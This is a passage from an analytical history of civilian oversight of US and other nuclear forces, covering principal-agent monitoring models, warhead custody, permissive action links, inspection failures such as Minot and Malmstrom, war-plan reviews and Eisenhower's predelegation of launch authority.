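Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 0.5 and *p* is 10. The expected penalty is then 5*m*, which is greater than *b* only if *m* is greater than 0.2, so civilians must monitor more than 20 per cent of the time.

If a sharper disagreement over policy raises the officer's gain to 3, civilians must check more than 60 per cent of the time. If the officer wants the same thing as the civilians, *b* is zero or less and the civilians hardly need to check. Huntington hoped professionalism would produce roughly this situation.

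Feaver's point about punishment requires another term, *q*, for the probability that civilians punish a departure they have detected. The expected penalty becomes *m* × *d* × *q* × *p*. If officers think civilians will punish only one detected departure in ten, the expected penalty cannot exceed 0.5 even when civilians look every time. Officers would then shirk under constant observation, as Feaver believes they did in the 1990s.

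Civilians might prefer to look less often and punish more harshly. With a penalty of 100, and punishment certain again, they would need to look just over 2 per cent of the time. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* credits James Mirrlees with showing in 1974 that some principal-agent models lead naturally to this "burn them in oil" solution. But rules of fairness and constitutional limits require governments to make the punishment fit the crime. Civilians may also hesitate to impose a very heavy penalty, in which case *q* falls as *p* rises.

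So far *m* has been fixed, but civilians choose it. Let *c* be the cost to them of looking and *h* the harm they avert by catching a departure. If the officer departs with probability *s*, looking is worthwhile when *s* × *d* × *h* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1 and *h* is 20, *s* must be above 0.1. If officers always complied, civilians would stop looking, and officers would then start to depart. The two sides are in balance when civilians look 20 per cent of the time and officers depart 10 per cent of the time.

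In that balance, a heavier penalty lets civilians look less often but does not reduce departures, because the penalty *p* does not affect whether looking is worthwhile for them. The civilians do better if they can commit in advance to looking slightly more than 20 per cent of the time, whether or not they expect to find anything, because the officer then has no reason to depart. This is an argument for compulsory inspections with a fixed budget, which an official cannot cancel after a few quiet years.

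### Where nuclear use breaks the model

Nobody can recall a missile after launch, so civilians who discover an unauthorised launch only then avert none of the harm. In that case *h* is zero and monitoring is useless, unless fear of punishment deterred the officer beforehand. But an officer under nuclear attack may not expect to survive, or may expect no courts to be left afterwards.

The condition for compliance also leaves out the size of the harm. Civilians can use it to predict when a calculating officer will comply, but they have to guess the values of *b*, *d* and *p*. Suppose they guess well enough to deter 999 officers in every thousand. That rate would be excellent for preventing false expense claims, but it is far too low if each officer can fire a nuclear weapon.

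In ordinary matters, civilians can correct their guesses by watching what happens, and officers learn from cases such as MacArthur's. Neither group has such experience with nuclear use, because no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Feaver considered whether defeat in war could serve as punishment for a badly run military, but decided that even conventional wars are too rare for this.

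The principal-agent model works much better for the routine tasks that surround nuclear weapons than for their launch. Crews guard warheads, units report on their readiness and planners revise target lists year after year. Civilians can find faults in this work and dismiss the people responsible before anything irreversible happens. They cannot rely on deterring an unauthorized launch, so they need to prevent it, for example by withholding the code that unlocks the weapon.

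Physical controls cannot cover everything, because somebody must be able to fire the weapons when the proper order comes. When officers no longer fear punishment, their obedience depends on what they themselves want to do. The professionalism Huntington described therefore matters more in controlling nuclear weapons than in budget disputes, and so does the choice of whom to put in charge.

The principle that civilians have the right to be wrong is also harder to defend when the decision is whether to use nuclear weapons. Agency theorists want officers to argue against a foolish order and then carry it out. This makes sense when voters can see the results and replace the leader who gave the order, but a nuclear war might prevent them from doing so. An officer who refused a lawful but reckless order to strike first would be shirking in Feaver's sense, though many people would welcome the refusal.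 Agency theory helps explain what civilians would lose by granting officers a general right to refuse, but it was not designed for weighing that loss against the destruction of a country.

### Why civilians defer to military expertise

Agency theory emphasizes what officers know and civilians do not, which seems to imply that civilians with better information would get their way more often. Friend and Weiner (2022) tested this idea in *Principals with Agency* on three areas of American policy where the military's view prevailed.

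In the first case, special operations, the military had nearly all the expertise, and the Reagan and George W. Bush administrations largely adopted the special operators' own view of what their forces were for. In cyber operations, private companies and civilian agencies also knew a great deal. Bush and Obama both initially preferred defence, but the government came to accept the military's case for attack. There is less evidence on cyber operations, because most of the debate was secret and the United States has never admitted to the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges.

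The nuclear case is the most detailed. Obama said in Prague in 2009 that he wanted to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons, and his administration tried three times to make this policy.

The first attempt was the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which relied less on the military than earlier reviews had. After Obama rejected a traditional first draft, Jim Miller, a Pentagon official who had written his doctoral thesis on reducing nuclear arsenals, took over the work. Obama, Miller and Vice President Biden leaned towards promising either never to use nuclear weapons first or to keep them only for answering a nuclear attack. The secretaries of defense and state and the head of STRATCOM objected that this would reduce flexibility and alarm allies. Obama suggested a compromise that made deterring nuclear attack the weapons' "fundamental role" but not their only one.

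In November 2011 Obama ordered a review of targeting, aiming to go below the 1,550 strategic warheads allowed by the New START treaty with Russia. General Kehler, then head of STRATCOM, gave detailed briefings on the war plan over four months. In an earlier review of Afghanistan policy, the military had offered several options, of which only its favourite was obviously suitable. This time the White House staff named specific numbers of weapons and asked what each would mean for targeting. The Joint Staff was reluctant to do the work, but the military's analysis eventually showed that a smaller arsenal could cover every necessary target. Kehler and the service chiefs still refused to endorse reductions in public unless Russia made similar ones. The review took almost two years and ended without further cuts. Friend and Weiner cite the journalist Fred Kaplan's finding that Obama feared losing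 the chiefs' support for other policies.

The last attempt came in 2016, when Obama considered renouncing first use and reducing the number of land-based missiles. His science adviser and the White House director for arms control supported changes. Defense Secretary Ash Carter at first refused even to provide an analysis of a smaller missile force, saying its size was already settled. Obama adopted neither policy.

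Friend and Weiner conclude that civilians defer to the military by choice. Obama had well-informed civilian advisers, and during the targeting review the military's analysis supported his position. They think the most likely explanation is political. The public trusts the military, so a politician who follows its advice gains credibility and can share the blame if things go badly. If this is right, more civilian experts and looser secrecy rules would do little to strengthen civilian control.

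The study's evidence supports a narrower claim, that good information is not enough for civilians to prevail. Its authors partly acknowledge this, saying that their cases can rule out a lack of information as the cause of deference but cannot prove the political explanation. The military's preference won in all three cases, so they cannot show whether good information helps. That would require a comparison with cases in which civilians won.

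The 2016 episode is particularly ambiguous. Carter, the energy secretary and the secretary of state, all civilians, opposed renouncing first use. According to Kaplan, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs played only a minor part in the decisive meeting. Friend and Weiner answer that Obama had overruled these secretaries on other matters. The targeting review is stronger evidence, because the officers' refusal to endorse a cut mattered even after their own calculations had shown it was feasible.

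### Dependence on whoever briefs the president

According to CSIS, the launch decision itself makes civilian control precarious. If one person decides, whoever supplies most of that person's information and criteria has enormous influence over the decision, and nobody can reverse its effects.

The criteria used to compare nuclear options matter as much as the facts about them. In Blair's reconstruction, the STRATCOM commander tells the president how many deaths each option would cause. A president might choose differently if the briefing compared the options by how many enemy missiles each would destroy. The disease experiment that Dahl cites suggests that a change of wording could have this effect even if no one said anything false or meant to mislead.

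CSIS seems to disagree with Friend and Weiner about whether presidents depend on the military because they must or because they choose to. The time available explains much of the difference. Obama's targeting review lasted almost two years, and he could consult anyone he liked. A president with seven minutes between the briefing and the order has no time to commission a second opinion and must depend on the military, although earlier civilian choices helped to create that dependence. Presidents and defense secretaries can decide in peacetime who will join the call, what the briefing must include and which options the planners prepare.

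### How agency theorists can reply

An agency theorist can accept most of Friend and Weiner's history, because Feaver never claimed that information alone decides who wins. The political strength of each side also affects whether officers expect punishment, so a popular military facing a cautious president should get its way more often. Intrusive monitoring also had a small success in the targeting review, when the White House staff changed the question and an unwilling Joint Staff produced an answer that helped the president.

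The refusal to endorse the cuts looks more like bargaining than concealment. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* predicts that in limited wars, tacit bargaining over how much the president will commit to a crisis will become more common as civilians get better at monitoring the military and officers see their autonomy disappearing. By the same logic, chiefs who can no longer hide the facts about targeting can still set conditions for their support.

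A bolder reply is that civilians who choose to defer to the military have not lost control. In Feaver's view, civilians decide which matters to delegate, and a president who follows military advice to save political capital for another fight has made such a decision. Friend and Weiner partly agree, since they distinguish deferring for political benefit from deferring out of ignorance or weakness, but they still consider the incentives unhealthy.

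Taken too far, this reply would make the theory untestable. If a president who overrules the generals is in control, and one who gives way to them has merely chosen to delegate, then no outcome could count as a failure of control. Feaver prevents this by requiring that civilians decide in substance as well as in name, but applying that requirement means knowing what the civilians wanted before the bargaining began. Obama's Prague speech provides that evidence for his nuclear policy. A president who first hears the options during an attack may have no earlier preference to compare with the decision, which would make it hard to tell how much of the choice was the president's own.

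## How civilians have watched and restrained nuclear forces

The American government first tried to make an unauthorised nuclear launch physically difficult by the most drastic method, keeping the weapons in civilian rather than military hands. Over the next twenty years it gave up civilian custody and came to rely on locks, rules about who may go near a weapon, inspections and reviews of the war plan.

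### Civilian custody of the warheads

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed all American bombs under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was run by five civilians. Arrangements that keep the ability to use nuclear weapons with top leaders are called assertive control, which Feaver traces to this period.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the stockpile in the last weeks of 1946. According to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), President Truman was shocked to learn in April 1947 that the country had only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent teams to assemble them. He got the number from the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, a civilian who could count the bombs because the AEC had custody of them.

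James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, asked Truman in July 1948 to hand the weapons to the armed forces. He argued that crews had to know a bomb's defects before they used it in war, and that divided responsibility could cause confusion in a surprise attack. Lilienthal replied that the bomb was a unique instrument with wide political consequences, and that the AEC could maintain and improve it more efficiently. Truman sided with Lilienthal. Wainstein reports in *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* that the president did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" to decide when to drop an atomic bomb. Truman also told Forrestal that the coming election had influenced him. His budget director thought it a terrible idea to give the bombs to services that were quarrelling with each other and disobeying instructions.

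Civilian custody of the bombs slowed the bombers, but probably by less than the military implied. In 1948 General George Kenney, who led Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, warned that it would take up to five days to get a single loaded bomber into the air. Much of the delay came from assembling the bombs. A trained team needed 24 to 36 hours to assemble one, and planners could count on only two teams.

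Military personnel gradually took over the custodians' work. At a storage site code-named Baker, 11 AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. In March 1951 the AEC's chairman said AEC custody had become an empty concept because the military was doing so much of the job.

The transfer could be gradual because the early bombs' nuclear cores were in separate capsules. Truman could send the rest of each bomb overseas while the AEC kept the cores at home. By the end of July 1950, 89 sets of non-nuclear parts were in Britain. On 6 April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman released nine complete bombs and assigned them personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. The AEC's chairman heard about the request indirectly, and Truman had already decided by the time the chairman reached him.

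The balance then shifted quickly, as Wainstein's figures show.

| Year | Weapons held by the AEC | Weapons held by the military |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 |

President Eisenhower tried to keep the most powerful nuclear weapons in civilian hands. In 1955 he ruled that weapons above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, would stay in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) even at military bases. The AEC sent civilian custodians to bomber bases and ships, but this proved impractical at sea. In the autumn of 1956 it began naming the commanding officers themselves as its custodians, which left no separate civilian to watch them. Eisenhower ended the arrangement in 1959.

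By 1966 the AEC held only about 1,800 weapons, roughly 6 per cent of the stockpile, and it proposed to give them up. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, which eliminated 36 posts and saved $293,000 a year. Civilian custody had worked best when the bombs were few, slow to prepare and stored in pieces. By 1967 warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time for a decision had shrunk from hours to minutes, so civilians could no longer hold back a vital part without weakening the force.

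### Permissive action links

American custody of the nuclear weapons assigned to allies in Europe was supposed to ensure that nobody could obtain one without authorisation except by force. But in 1960, allied squadrons began keeping aircraft on 15-minute alert with complete American bombs attached. Late that year, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, toured the bases. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went along, later recalled a single young American sentry with a rifle guarding armed aircraft. The committee doubted that the arrangement was legal and recommended a coded lock, or PAL, on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

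President Kennedy shared the committee's concern. The National Security Archive describes how he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962):

1. Stop one deranged individual from using a weapon.
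2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner expected the locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter troops from acting on their own. He did not think the locks could fully protect a stolen weapon unless engineers also found a way to make it destroy itself when someone tampered with them. His review did not cover the legal question.

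On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest of five options for locking nuclear weapons, which covered American as well as allied forces under NATO. Wiesner estimated that it would cost about $23 million and be finished in August 1964. Locks for only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on alert would have cost about $3 million. Engineers planned an electromechanical lock that opened with a number code for longer-range missiles and many bombs. For some other bombs, they planned a simpler combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. They had no lock ready for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield missile. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme precedence over other work.

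How well a PAL controls a weapon depends on how well people control its code. Wiesner pointed out that a headquarters at any level could hold the code and, in an emergency, release it to the American custodian beside the weapon. The force would then be as ready to fire as it had been before the locks were installed, and the custodian would again be the main safeguard.

The Minuteman missiles in American silos are the best-known example of this difficulty. A memorandum in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* shows that officials were considering a permissive link for them by August 1963. Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that SAC had set the unlocking code to eight zeros and left it there until 1977, because it worried more about delay than about unauthorised launch. He said the crews' checklist included making sure the dials were at zero. Robert McNamara, the defense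 secretary who had pressed for the locks, told Blair he was shocked. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

Blair had served in a launch crew in the 1970s, so his account deserves weight, but outsiders cannot settle the matter without a public record of the settings. Whichever side is right, McNamara's reaction shows that the official most responsible for the locks did not know firsthand how the Air Force had set them.

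### The two-person rule and personnel screening

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other makes a mistake or tries something forbidden. In a Minuteman launch centre, the key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both at once. The rule requires extra staff but protects well against a single disturbed or disloyal person. It is weaker against two people who conspire, and it does little to prevent an error when both people share the same mistaken belief.

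Civilian leaders approved the general rules and left the daily work to the armed services. In November 1963, President Kennedy approved procedures for setting nuclear weapon safety rules and asked for a summary of the general rules and the procedures for the locks (Kennedy, 1963).

Since the early 1960s, the Pentagon has also screened the people who handle the weapons, through its Personnel Reliability Program. Commanders and medical staff check candidates before they start, then watch for heavy drinking, drug use, mental illness and other signs of unreliability. According to figures the Pentagon gave Congress, the services removed roughly 5,000 of about 119,000 certified people in 1977. That may mean the programme was catching problems, or that it had let too many unsuitable people in. The figure also does not measure how many problems went unnoticed.

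Screening can also remove people for asking awkward questions. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The Air Force needs crews who will obey a valid order within minutes, so it cannot also expect them to check a reckless one.

### Inspections, Minot and the missile crews

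The military conducts most inspections of its own nuclear forces. The Air Force and the Navy examine their units' security, paperwork and weapons handling, and a Pentagon agency separately checks some of the results. Civilian officials learn mainly what the inspectors report. A unit that fails can lose its certification to handle nuclear weapons until it improves, so commanders take the inspections seriously.

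The system failed badly at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota on 29 August 2007. Crews were supposed to load a B-52 bomber with twelve cruise missiles carrying dummy warheads, for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the missiles were to be retired. Six of the missiles they loaded had real nuclear warheads. The people who collected, moved and loaded the missiles did not check them properly, and the bomber's navigator looked only at the missiles under one wing, which all had dummy warheads. The aircraft stood overnight at Minot, flew to Louisiana and stood for hours more before a crew at Barksdale noticed the mistake. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that the six warheads were missing from storage.

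A nuclear explosion was very unlikely, because nobody had armed the weapons. Custody failed because several groups in succession were supposed to check the warheads, and each assumed that the previous one had done so. Adding a second person to each group would not have helped much, since everyone shared the same false belief.

The Air Force relieved four commanders that autumn and decertified more than 60 other personnel. The following spring the Pentagon discovered that it had mistakenly sent fuses for Minuteman warheads to Taiwan instead of helicopter batteries. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian secretary, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. Few civilians have punished a nuclear failure so severely. Gates could do so because neither mistake had caused an explosion and both had left written records. In 2009 the Air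 Force put its bombers and missiles under a new Global Strike Command, partly to give nuclear work more attention.

More attention also created problems. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly test of launch procedures. Investigators looking into illegal drugs had found the test answers in text messages. The number of officers under suspicion rose from 34 to 92, about half of the base's missile crews. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

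The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100. Deborah Lee James, the civilian secretary of the Air Force, said the pressure for perfect scores had created a climate of fear. Many of those who cheated could probably have passed honestly. Reviews ordered by Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel later that year also criticised excessive inspections, which took up crews' time and encouraged them to hide small faults. The inspection game in the previous section shows why civilians should commit to regular checks, but it assumes that the inspector measures what matters. At Malmstrom, civilians could learn little from the near-perfect scores about how well the crews knew their work, and the cheating was discovered only by accident.

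### Civilian review of the war plans

Civilians have to read the war plan to judge whether an authorised attack would make sense, because locks and inspections cannot reveal this. The first serious attempt to do so shows why officers may not be the best judges of their own plans. In 1948 the Air Force secretary assured Forrestal that General Vandenberg was "absolutely certain" his bombers could deliver atomic bombs wherever he wanted. Truman heard Vandenberg's briefing in April 1949 and asked for an independent estimate of how many would get through and what they would achieve.

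Truman waited ten months for an answer. According to Wainstein, the evaluators found that supplies were too short and likely bomber losses too high for the whole offensive to go as planned. The atomic part could succeed only if Soviet air defences were no better than assumed and the Air Force secured more bases, fuel and transport. The Joint Chiefs had also told the evaluators to leave out the bombing's effect on Soviet military power and will to fight, so Truman learned much less about that than about whether the bombers would reach their targets.

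By 1960 SAC and the Navy had a combined target plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). In November 1960 Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha to examine it. Kistiakowsky found that the planners had set such high standards of destruction that they assigned several large weapons to many targets. Eisenhower told an aide that the findings frightened him, but he approved the plan shortly before leaving office.

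McNamara visited Omaha in February 1961 and found a war plan that officers had designed to be carried out as a whole. At full strength, it would send more than 3,000 weapons against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. China would be hit even if it had taken no part in the war. Daniel Ellsberg, then a Pentagon consultant, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* that he drafted a question for the White House to send to the Joint Chiefs, asking how many people the attack would kill. They answered that 275 million people would die at once in the Soviet Union and China, and that the toll would reach 325 million within six months. No president had asked for this estimate, though the Chiefs evidently had it ready.

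McNamara's staff ordered a revision, which took effect in 1962. It separated some targets so that a president could hold back attacks on cities or on particular countries. The smaller options were still enormous. Slocombe describes how, for decades afterwards, civilians asked for more flexibility while the military stressed certainty and effectiveness.

According to Slocombe, who took part in the review, it became routine. Officers briefed each year's plan up the chain of command, and it could not take effect until the secretary of defense approved it. A small civilian staff checked whether the plan followed the president's guidance and covered the right contingencies. It did not usually examine individual weapons and timings, which were extremely complex and, Slocombe suggests, arguably irrelevant to policy.

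The review of 1989–91 casts doubt on that division of labour. Franklin Miller, a civilian official working for Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, insisted on seeing how the planners matched weapons to targets. Fred Kaplan writes in *The Bomb* that Miller's team found nearly 700 weapons aimed at Moscow and its surroundings. The team also found that the planners had separately targeted Soviet tanks, the factories that made them and the steel mills that supplied the factories. When the civilians asked how many weapons the president's guidance required, they learned that nobody had worked it out and that the planners simply assigned every weapon they had.

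Miller's team concluded that just under 6,000 weapons, about half the number in the plan, could meet the same guidance. The cut required no change in policy. Earlier reviewers had compared the plan's principles with the president's and missed the excess, which was in the details. Miller had important help from General George Lee Butler, who took charge of SAC in January 1991, went through the target list himself and was appalled by it. Civilians had the formal right to see the plan throughout the Cold War, but they used that right fully only when a persistent official had support from Cheney and, later, Butler.

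### Budgets and reports to Congress

Congress initially had unusually strong powers over nuclear weapons. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, its own expert staff and the power to write legislation. A 1954 law required both the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 1958 Congress lengthened the waiting period for military nuclear agreements with allies from 30 to 60 days and gave itself the power to reject them. The committee could also stop a programme by delaying it. At its request, officials held up work on the Genie, an air-to-air nuclear rocket, in late 1959, and the programme ran out of money the following summer.

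The duty to report worked less well. NATO's supreme commander, an American general, ordered the alert for allied aircraft in January 1960, and crews began it in July. According to the US Department of Defense history, the committee complained that nobody had told it at the time, and that officials who waited for it to ask were not complying with the law. The subcommittee that visited Europe learned things that were not in the reports.

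Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. Legislators can still require the executive to conduct reviews and explain the results, as they did when they ordered a formal review of nuclear policy in 2000. The armed services committees are briefed on the president's nuclear guidance, but Slocombe notes that they do not receive the document itself. He also warns that more public and legislative pressure does not always lead to more restraint. Alarm about supposed "gaps" with the Soviet Union pushed several administrations to build more weapons than they might otherwise have thought necessary.

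### Near misses and the reliability debate

Civilian oversight depends heavily on what nuclear organisations report about their own mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan examined how far those reports can be trusted. He compared two competing theories of dangerous technology.

Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity networks, which do hazardous work with remarkably few disasters. They found that the leaders of such organisations put safety first and pay for backup systems. Staff train constantly, junior people may stop an operation when they see a danger, and everyone learns from small errors. Their findings became known as high reliability theory. Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that even with good management, a serious accident will eventually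 happen in a system whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and where one failure quickly leads to another.

Sagan tested the theories on American nuclear forces, whose record seemed to support La Porte. SAC was well funded, disciplined and intensively trained, and it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found a series of dangerous incidents in its files, many of them from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The sabotage alert set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on some missiles and then test-launched another from the same base as scheduled. At Malmstrom,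 officers and technicians hurrying to get the first Minuteman missiles ready improvised a way around safeguards against unauthorised launch.

Safety measures themselves caused some of these dangers. The Duluth alarm was meant to protect the bases. From 1961 SAC also kept an armed bomber near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the radar, SAC would have lost both at once, which might have looked like the start of an attack. Sagan uses such cases to argue that backups can fail together or cause accidents.

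He also thinks that organisations learn less from near misses than high reliability theory expects. An officer who reports one may damage his career and embarrass his unit. His superiors have reason to blame a junior operator instead of the design, or to describe the episode as proof that the safeguards worked. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking. Even honest people may read a narrow escape as a success if they believe their system is safe.

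La Porte replied in 1994, in *A Strawman Speaks Up*, that Sagan had misrepresented him. He said his group had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability and had never claimed that accidents were impossible. He also saw the two approaches as complementary. The correction is fair, but it leaves civilians with less reassurance, because the group's work, read this way, doesn't support any confident prediction about nuclear forces. Defenders of those forces can still point out that somebody or something stopped the sequence of events in every incident Sagan found.

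The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of one was 1 per cent in every year from 1945 to 1990. The chance of getting through all 45 years without one would then be about 64 per cent (0.99 to the power of 45). A far safer system would produce the same record, so counting accidents cannot distinguish the two. Near misses are much more common and could provide better evidence, but only if people report them. Sagan's work does not establish how likely an accident was, but it gives civilians good reason to send their own people to check rather than take a lack of bad news as proof of safety.

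### The fail-safe review of 1990–92

Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had long pressed for an outside examination of this kind. In 1990 Cheney agreed and asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead a committee on nuclear fail-safe and risk reduction. The committee searched the whole nuclear force for ways someone might use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority, and finished in 1992. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes such reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic, and calls for new ones that take account of AI.

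Most of the report remains secret. Its best-known result is that the Navy added a control to its missile submarines that requires a code from outside the submarine, reportedly completing the work in 1997. The Navy had resisted coded locks for thirty years after Kennedy's order, because a submarine might lose contact with headquarters just when it needed the code. It had relied instead on requiring many crew members to cooperate in a launch, so enough of them acting together could have fired the missiles without any order from the president.

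The timing suggests that such reviews depend on politics as well as engineering. The submarines had no locks throughout the Cold War, and the Navy accepted locks when the Soviet threat was disappearing and a slightly slower launch seemed to matter less. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much else the committee achieved, because they cannot compare its recommendations with what the services did. A single review also goes out of date; the missing warheads at Minot came to light 15 years after Kirkpatrick's committee finished.

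### Oversight in other nuclear states

Other governments have been just as reluctant to trust ordinary military custody. The Soviet Union gave its first nuclear weapons to the KGB, its security police, according to Slocombe. A separate directorate of the Defence Ministry later took charge of stored warheads, keeping them apart from the units that would fire them. France uses a special force of gendarmes, police with military status, to guard the government's control of the weapons independently of the air force and navy. In India, civilian scientists held the nuclear cores while the military held the missiles and aircraft. China has long kept most of its warheads in central storage under the Communist Party's military commission.

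Separate storage resembles AEC custody in the years of removable capsules. Both are harder to maintain when a country puts missiles on submarines or keeps them ready for quick launch, as India and China have begun to do. Britain chose instead to rely on its military personnel. Its submarines have no lock that needs a code from outside, and until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a cylindrical key similar to a bicycle lock key. British officials have argued that naval officers would not launch without proper orders, a view close to Huntington's faith in professionalism.

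Legislatures in other countries generally oversee nuclear forces less than the US Congress does. Slocombe observes that no country has acquired nuclear weapons after a meaningful public debate, and that even in democracies, parliaments knew little about the decision. Israel does not officially admit to having the weapons, so its parliament cannot openly debate how the government controls them. In Pakistan, the military-led Strategic Plans Division runs the arsenal and screens the staff who work on it.

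Born, Gill and Hänggi (2010) argue in *Governing the Bomb* that outsiders need to understand these domestic arrangements before they can hold governments responsible for the safety of their weapons. They cite the network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear designs and equipment abroad for years before Pakistan's government removed him in 2004. Khan was a civilian in charge of a weapons laboratory, whereas American debates about oversight have mostly concerned soldiers who might fire a weapon without permission.

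## Launch authority given to commanders in advance

Governments use locks, inspections and screening to stop officers from firing nuclear weapons without permission. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave a few senior officers that permission in advance. If they could not reach the president in time, they could lawfully start a nuclear attack on their own judgement. This practice, called predelegation, is the closest historical precedent for handing the decision to a machine, because in both cases leaders decide in advance how to respond to events they can only vaguely imagine.

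### When commanders gain the ability to fire

Feaver contrasts assertive control with delegative control, in which commanders hold the weapons and everything they need to fire them. The difference matters most if an enemy cuts communications. Under assertive control, the weapons would probably stay unused, either because leaders designed the system that way ("fail safe") or because an order to fire could not get through ("fail impotent"). Under delegative control, commanders would be likely to use them ("fail deadly").

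In *Beyond the Rubicon*, a study of India, Pakistan and South Africa, Arceneaux (2019) objects that this division treats control as fixed in time. Every state must hand its weapons to military operators before it can fire them, so he asks when each state does this. He adds a middle type, conditional control, in which leaders keep tight control in peacetime but, early in a crisis, give operators the ability to fire.

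| | Assertive | Conditional | Delegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When commanders can fire** | Late in a crisis | Early in a crisis | In peacetime |
| **Warheads and missiles** | Apart and dispersed | Close together | Assembled and ready |
| **Locks** | Extensive | Operators can bypass them | Few or none |
| **Main danger** | An enemy cuts off the leaders before they give the order | Unintended escalation | Accidental or unauthorised use |

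Conditional control is a riskier compromise than it sounds, because its most dangerous steps come at the start of a crisis. If soldiers fit warheads to missiles as a precaution, the enemy may think they are preparing to attack. Political leaders also lose influence over the forces when misjudgement is most likely.

The timing of delegation still matters when weapons have locks. Narang (2020), a political scientist who also treats delegation as a question of when it happens, notes that these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), can only delay the use of a weapon by whoever possesses it.

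### Eisenhower's instructions

The first advance authority was for air defence. *NSC 5602/1*, a 1956 policy paper that Wellerstein (2020) reproduces, left the president to decide what authorisation to give in advance. That April, Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against air attack under specified conditions. His approval covered the United States, its territories and the coastal air defence zones, according to the *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* by James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary.

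Officials then worked on broader rules, including a February 1957 draft titled *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*. Under the draft, commanders could use only the size and number of weapons they needed, and only against necessary military targets, and they had to report any use to the president immediately. Eisenhower approved a general authorisation on 22 May 1957, but the State Department and the Pentagon took more than two years to turn it into instructions.

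Eisenhower edited the drafts of the instructions himself. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the instructions would leak to allies, who might try to restrict nuclear use or expel American forces. Eisenhower answered that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. That December, according to the National Security Archive, he was also concerned that commanders might pass the authority down without his specific approval, for instance to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe.

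Burr (2001) published Eisenhower's instructions, with some passages still secret, in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. They allowed certain officers, including the heads of SAC and of the European and Atlantic commands, to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a lawful substitute. The attacks that qualified included a submarine missile attack on the United States, a nuclear attack on the country, and a major assault on major American forces abroad.

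For forces overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-bloc troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but Burr thinks he tolerated the risk because he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction.

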